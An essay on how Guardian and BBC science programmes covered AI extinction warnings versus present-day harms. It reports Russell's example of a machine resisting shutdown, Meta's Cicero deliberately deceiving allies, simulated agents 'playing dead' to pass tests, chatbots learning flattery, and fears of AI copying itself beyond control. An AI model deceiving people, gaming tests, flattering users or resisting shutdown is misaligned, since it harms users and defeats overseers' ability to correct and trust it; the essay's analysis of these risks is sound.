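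The Guardian presented none of Finlay's guests as a signatory of the extinction statement or a specialist in existential risk. Wooldridge was probably the best placed to discuss the larger fears, and he was sceptical of them.

### Ian Sample's episodes on severe risks

Sample did interview people who worked on the worst dangers. In The Guardian's *Stuart Russell on why now is the time to start thinking* (2019), three and a half years before the pause letter, he talked to Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, about superintelligence. Russell had just published *Human Compatible*, in which he traces the danger to machines with fixed goals. A capable machine told only to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone switching it off, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. Russell's remedy is to leave the machine unsure what people want. If someone reaches for the switch, it can take this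 as a sign that it has misunderstood, and let them switch it off.

Russell later signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, so the *Science Weekly* team already knew one of the most prominent signatories when the warnings came out.

On 14 May 2024, Sample interviewed Dr Peter Park of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom the Guardian introduced as "an AI existential safety researcher". Park and four colleagues, including Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, had surveyed cases of deception by AI. Their main finding was that some systems had already learned to deceive people, even when developers had tried to make them honest.

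Their best example was Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. Players each command a European power, negotiate in private and then all move at the same time, so alliances are essential and betrayal is common. Meta said it had trained Cicero to be "largely honest and helpful" and never to backstab its allies on purpose. Park and his colleagues read the records of its games and found that it did backstab them on purpose. Playing as France in one game, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany that they could attack.

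Meta wanted Cicero to play Diplomacy honestly, but it lied when lying helped it to win. This was a small version of Hinton's worry about subgoals nobody asked for, although Diplomacy players expect lies and Cicero had no aims outside the game. Another case in the survey involved simulated organisms that learned to copy themselves slowly during a test that eliminated fast copiers. This is probably the "playing dead" of the episode's title. It suggests why deception would be more serious than other faults, because a system that behaves well only when tested can pass the checks that developers rely on. According to the Guardian, Park explained that the problem would be hard to tackle while AI remained a "black box", meaning that nobody can read a system's reasons from its inner workings.

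In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had made a model, Mythos Preview, that was too dangerous to release to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the company thought it could pose a severe risk to economies, public safety and national security. Sample asked Aisha Down about the decision in The Guardian's *Mythos*, released on 21 April, whose full title included the question of whether the fears were "panic or PR". They discussed Anthropic's strategy and whether the model might finally lead to more regulation. The Guardian credits the episode to five people (Sample, Finlay and colleagues, 2026) without giving their roles. Finlay has both produced and presented the podcast, so she may have worked on this episode off air.

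"Panic or PR" leaves out the possibility that the fears were justified. Some experts doubted in April that Mythos was as capable as Anthropic claimed. A few months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That did not show what Mythos could do, but it made fears of hacking by AI much harder to dismiss as panic. A company can also publicise a real danger for PR.

The most recent of these episodes, which the Guardian titled "'These risks are real'", came out on 20 October 2026. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, had warned in his annual speech that AI could "change the stakes" on existing and even new bioweapons. Sample asked Dr Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, to explain why and how.

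Inglesby had made his case before. The Cipher Brief's *Assessing the Dangers of AI and Biosecurity* cites a report in which his center warned that AI models could soon make it much easier to bring back extinct viruses, or to recreate dangerous ones that now exist only in laboratories. Inglesby argued that the United States and other countries needed to build safeguards. American intelligence agencies believe that China, North Korea and Russia can probably already make traditional biological weapons, so AI would be most useful to groups that lack a state's laboratories and experts.

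Scientists have shown that AI can help to produce new viruses. Researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University posted one such result in September 2025, though their viruses infect bacteria, not people. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) argued for several layers of defence before anyone demonstrates an effective weapon. One expert quoted in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) accepted that a weapon-maker would still face many practical barriers, but asked how likely it was that, with so many people working in the field, nobody would succeed within five years. The virologist Jason Kaelber told Wiley in *The Real Risk of AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber and Wiley, 2026) that he thinks the danger is real but would not end civilisation.

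If Kaelber is right, AI bioweapons fall between existential risk and present-day harm. An engineered epidemic could kill millions of people without destroying humanity's future. The risk from Mythos is similar, because a collapse of banking or hospital software would be a disaster, but people could recover from it. Sample's two episodes from 2026 were about these intermediate risks, which a choice between extinction and everyday harm leaves out.

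### How the BBC covered the extinction statement

In June 2023 Radio 4's *Inside Science* gave the extinction statement an item of its own, which *Science Weekly* had not done. In BBC's *AI and human extinction* (2023), the presenter Gareth Mitchell asked two academics, Emily Bender and Stephen Cave, whether the concerns were justified or "overblown scaremongering". Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, was among the best-known critics of the warnings. Cave directed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, which studies both the near-term and long-term effects of AI.

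The programme lasted just under 28 minutes and also covered wildflower meadows and the DNA of Balto, a 1920s sled dog. Its AI item was therefore probably no longer than a typical *Science Weekly* episode, so Finlay or Sample would have had time to do the same.

But the BBC did not pair a critic with a signatory who was campaigning about extinction. Cave had argued in 2019, with his colleague Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, that researchers should connect near-term and long-term concerns. A discussion listed by the AI Now Institute, on whether existential warnings are valid or a distraction, had a wider range of contributors, including Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the statement, and Sarah Myers West, the institute's director.

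### Do extinction warnings distract from present-day harms?

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in Scientific American in 2023 that AI's real harms deserved more attention than "end-of-humanity hype". A Nature editorial that June made a similar argument. The argument holds even if the people giving the warnings are sincere. Lawmakers, journalists and funders have limited time and money. Biased software and deepfake pornography already harm people, and governments could act on both now, whereas rules against a future catastrophe can wait for future models. A company therefore gives up little by endorsing the warning, and can seem responsible while resisting rules for the products it sells today. The warning may even help sell those products, because it makes the technology seem very powerful. Investors may then invest more, and governments may want to build the technology before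 a rival does.

The suspicion persisted in September 2026, when the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina wondered in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* whether the latest warnings were accurate, a way to raise valuations before a stock-market flotation, or a distraction from AI companies' wealth, power and use of natural resources. She guessed that the truth was somewhere in the middle.

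The commercial motive is plausible for executives who signed the extinction statement and kept training larger models. It is a poor explanation for Hinton's behaviour, since he left the industry. A warning can also be true even if it is useful to a company.

The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied to *Nature* in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). He asked why people should not care about both kinds of risk, since regulators will have to deal with both and decisions made now may limit later choices. He also argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. Emergency departments follow the same reasoning when they admit many patients with chest pain who turn out to be well, because sending home one who is having a heart attack would be much worse.

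Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them the day before the launch. NASA's management estimated the risk of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers estimated it at nearer 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests a limit closer to that of commercial aviation, which he puts at about one serious accident in 10 million flights. By that standard, a sceptic who is 99% sure that AI will not destroy humanity still accepts a 1% risk that it will, which is far too high to dismiss the subject.

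One objection is that anyone could then demand attention by imagining a large enough disaster, however far-fetched. Price accepts this as a general problem but replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. That is true of many of the published figures, but they are guesses, as the experts often admit, so Price's answer depends on how much weight expert guesses deserve. I would give them enough to justify an hour of a science programme's year, though halting a technology would take much more justification.

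A twice-weekly programme can cover both catastrophe and present-day harm, even with limited airtime. Five days before the bioweapons episode, Sample presented one about employers using AI to monitor their staff, the danger Wooldridge had described in 2023.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether the warnings make the public care less about present-day harms. The experiments took place in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences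 in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment, people who read them rated AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms. In every group of the third and largest experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

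One exception came in the second experiment, where the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not recur in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. The article's title is therefore a little firmer than its results, which show no consistent distraction.

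Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. The experiments are good evidence that a frightening headline does not drive out people's other worries. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, because participants read five headlines and answered straight away. Hoes and Gilardi also did not measure how lawmakers spend their time or how editors fill their programmes. Time is limited in both cases, so this is where Bender, Hanna and Nature's editors had most reason to expect a diversion.

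There is also some evidence that extinction holds the public's attention poorly. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that campaigns about it had not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to picture exponential growth. Concern rose more when messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. Finlay's episodes on companions and delusions covered relationships and mental health, so they may have raised listeners' concern about AI more than an episode on extinction would have.

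### What a listener misses when only present-day harms are covered

Someone who heard only about electricity, delusions and elections could be very worried about AI without knowing the argument about extinction, including the idea that a system might resist being switched off. They might not have heard that argument elsewhere either. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described how public talk of extinction faded after 2023 as people got used to AI at work and at school.

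They would also miss the possibility that AI could speed up its own development. Axios describes the fear that an AI could help build a much stronger version of itself before people understand the first one. If the first AI's goals differed from its makers', the stronger version could have the same fault and be harder to monitor or contain. Problems with today's chatbots give little idea of how fast that could happen.

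Journalists usually report a harm after it has happened, and regulators can then correct it. This works for chatbots that flatter vulnerable users, because developers can change the next version. It would fail for a disaster that left nobody able to learn from it. The remedies also differ, since better planning rules for datacentres would not help contain a model that could copy itself to other computers.

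When the programme does not discuss extinction, listeners also do not hear why Yann LeCun thinks the danger is remote, or how a sceptic would answer Russell's coffee machine example. They therefore have little basis for judging a post like Coxon's.

Present-day harms can, however, introduce the larger argument. Developers who train a chatbot on users' ratings want it to be helpful, but sometimes it learns to flatter people instead. Cicero's lies similarly came from training that rewarded success at the game. Russell worries that the same gap between what people want and what they reward would be much more dangerous in a system they could no longer correct. An episode about delusional chatbot users could explain that in a few minutes, although the description of Finlay's interview with Morrin mentions only the risk to users and how to make the models safer.
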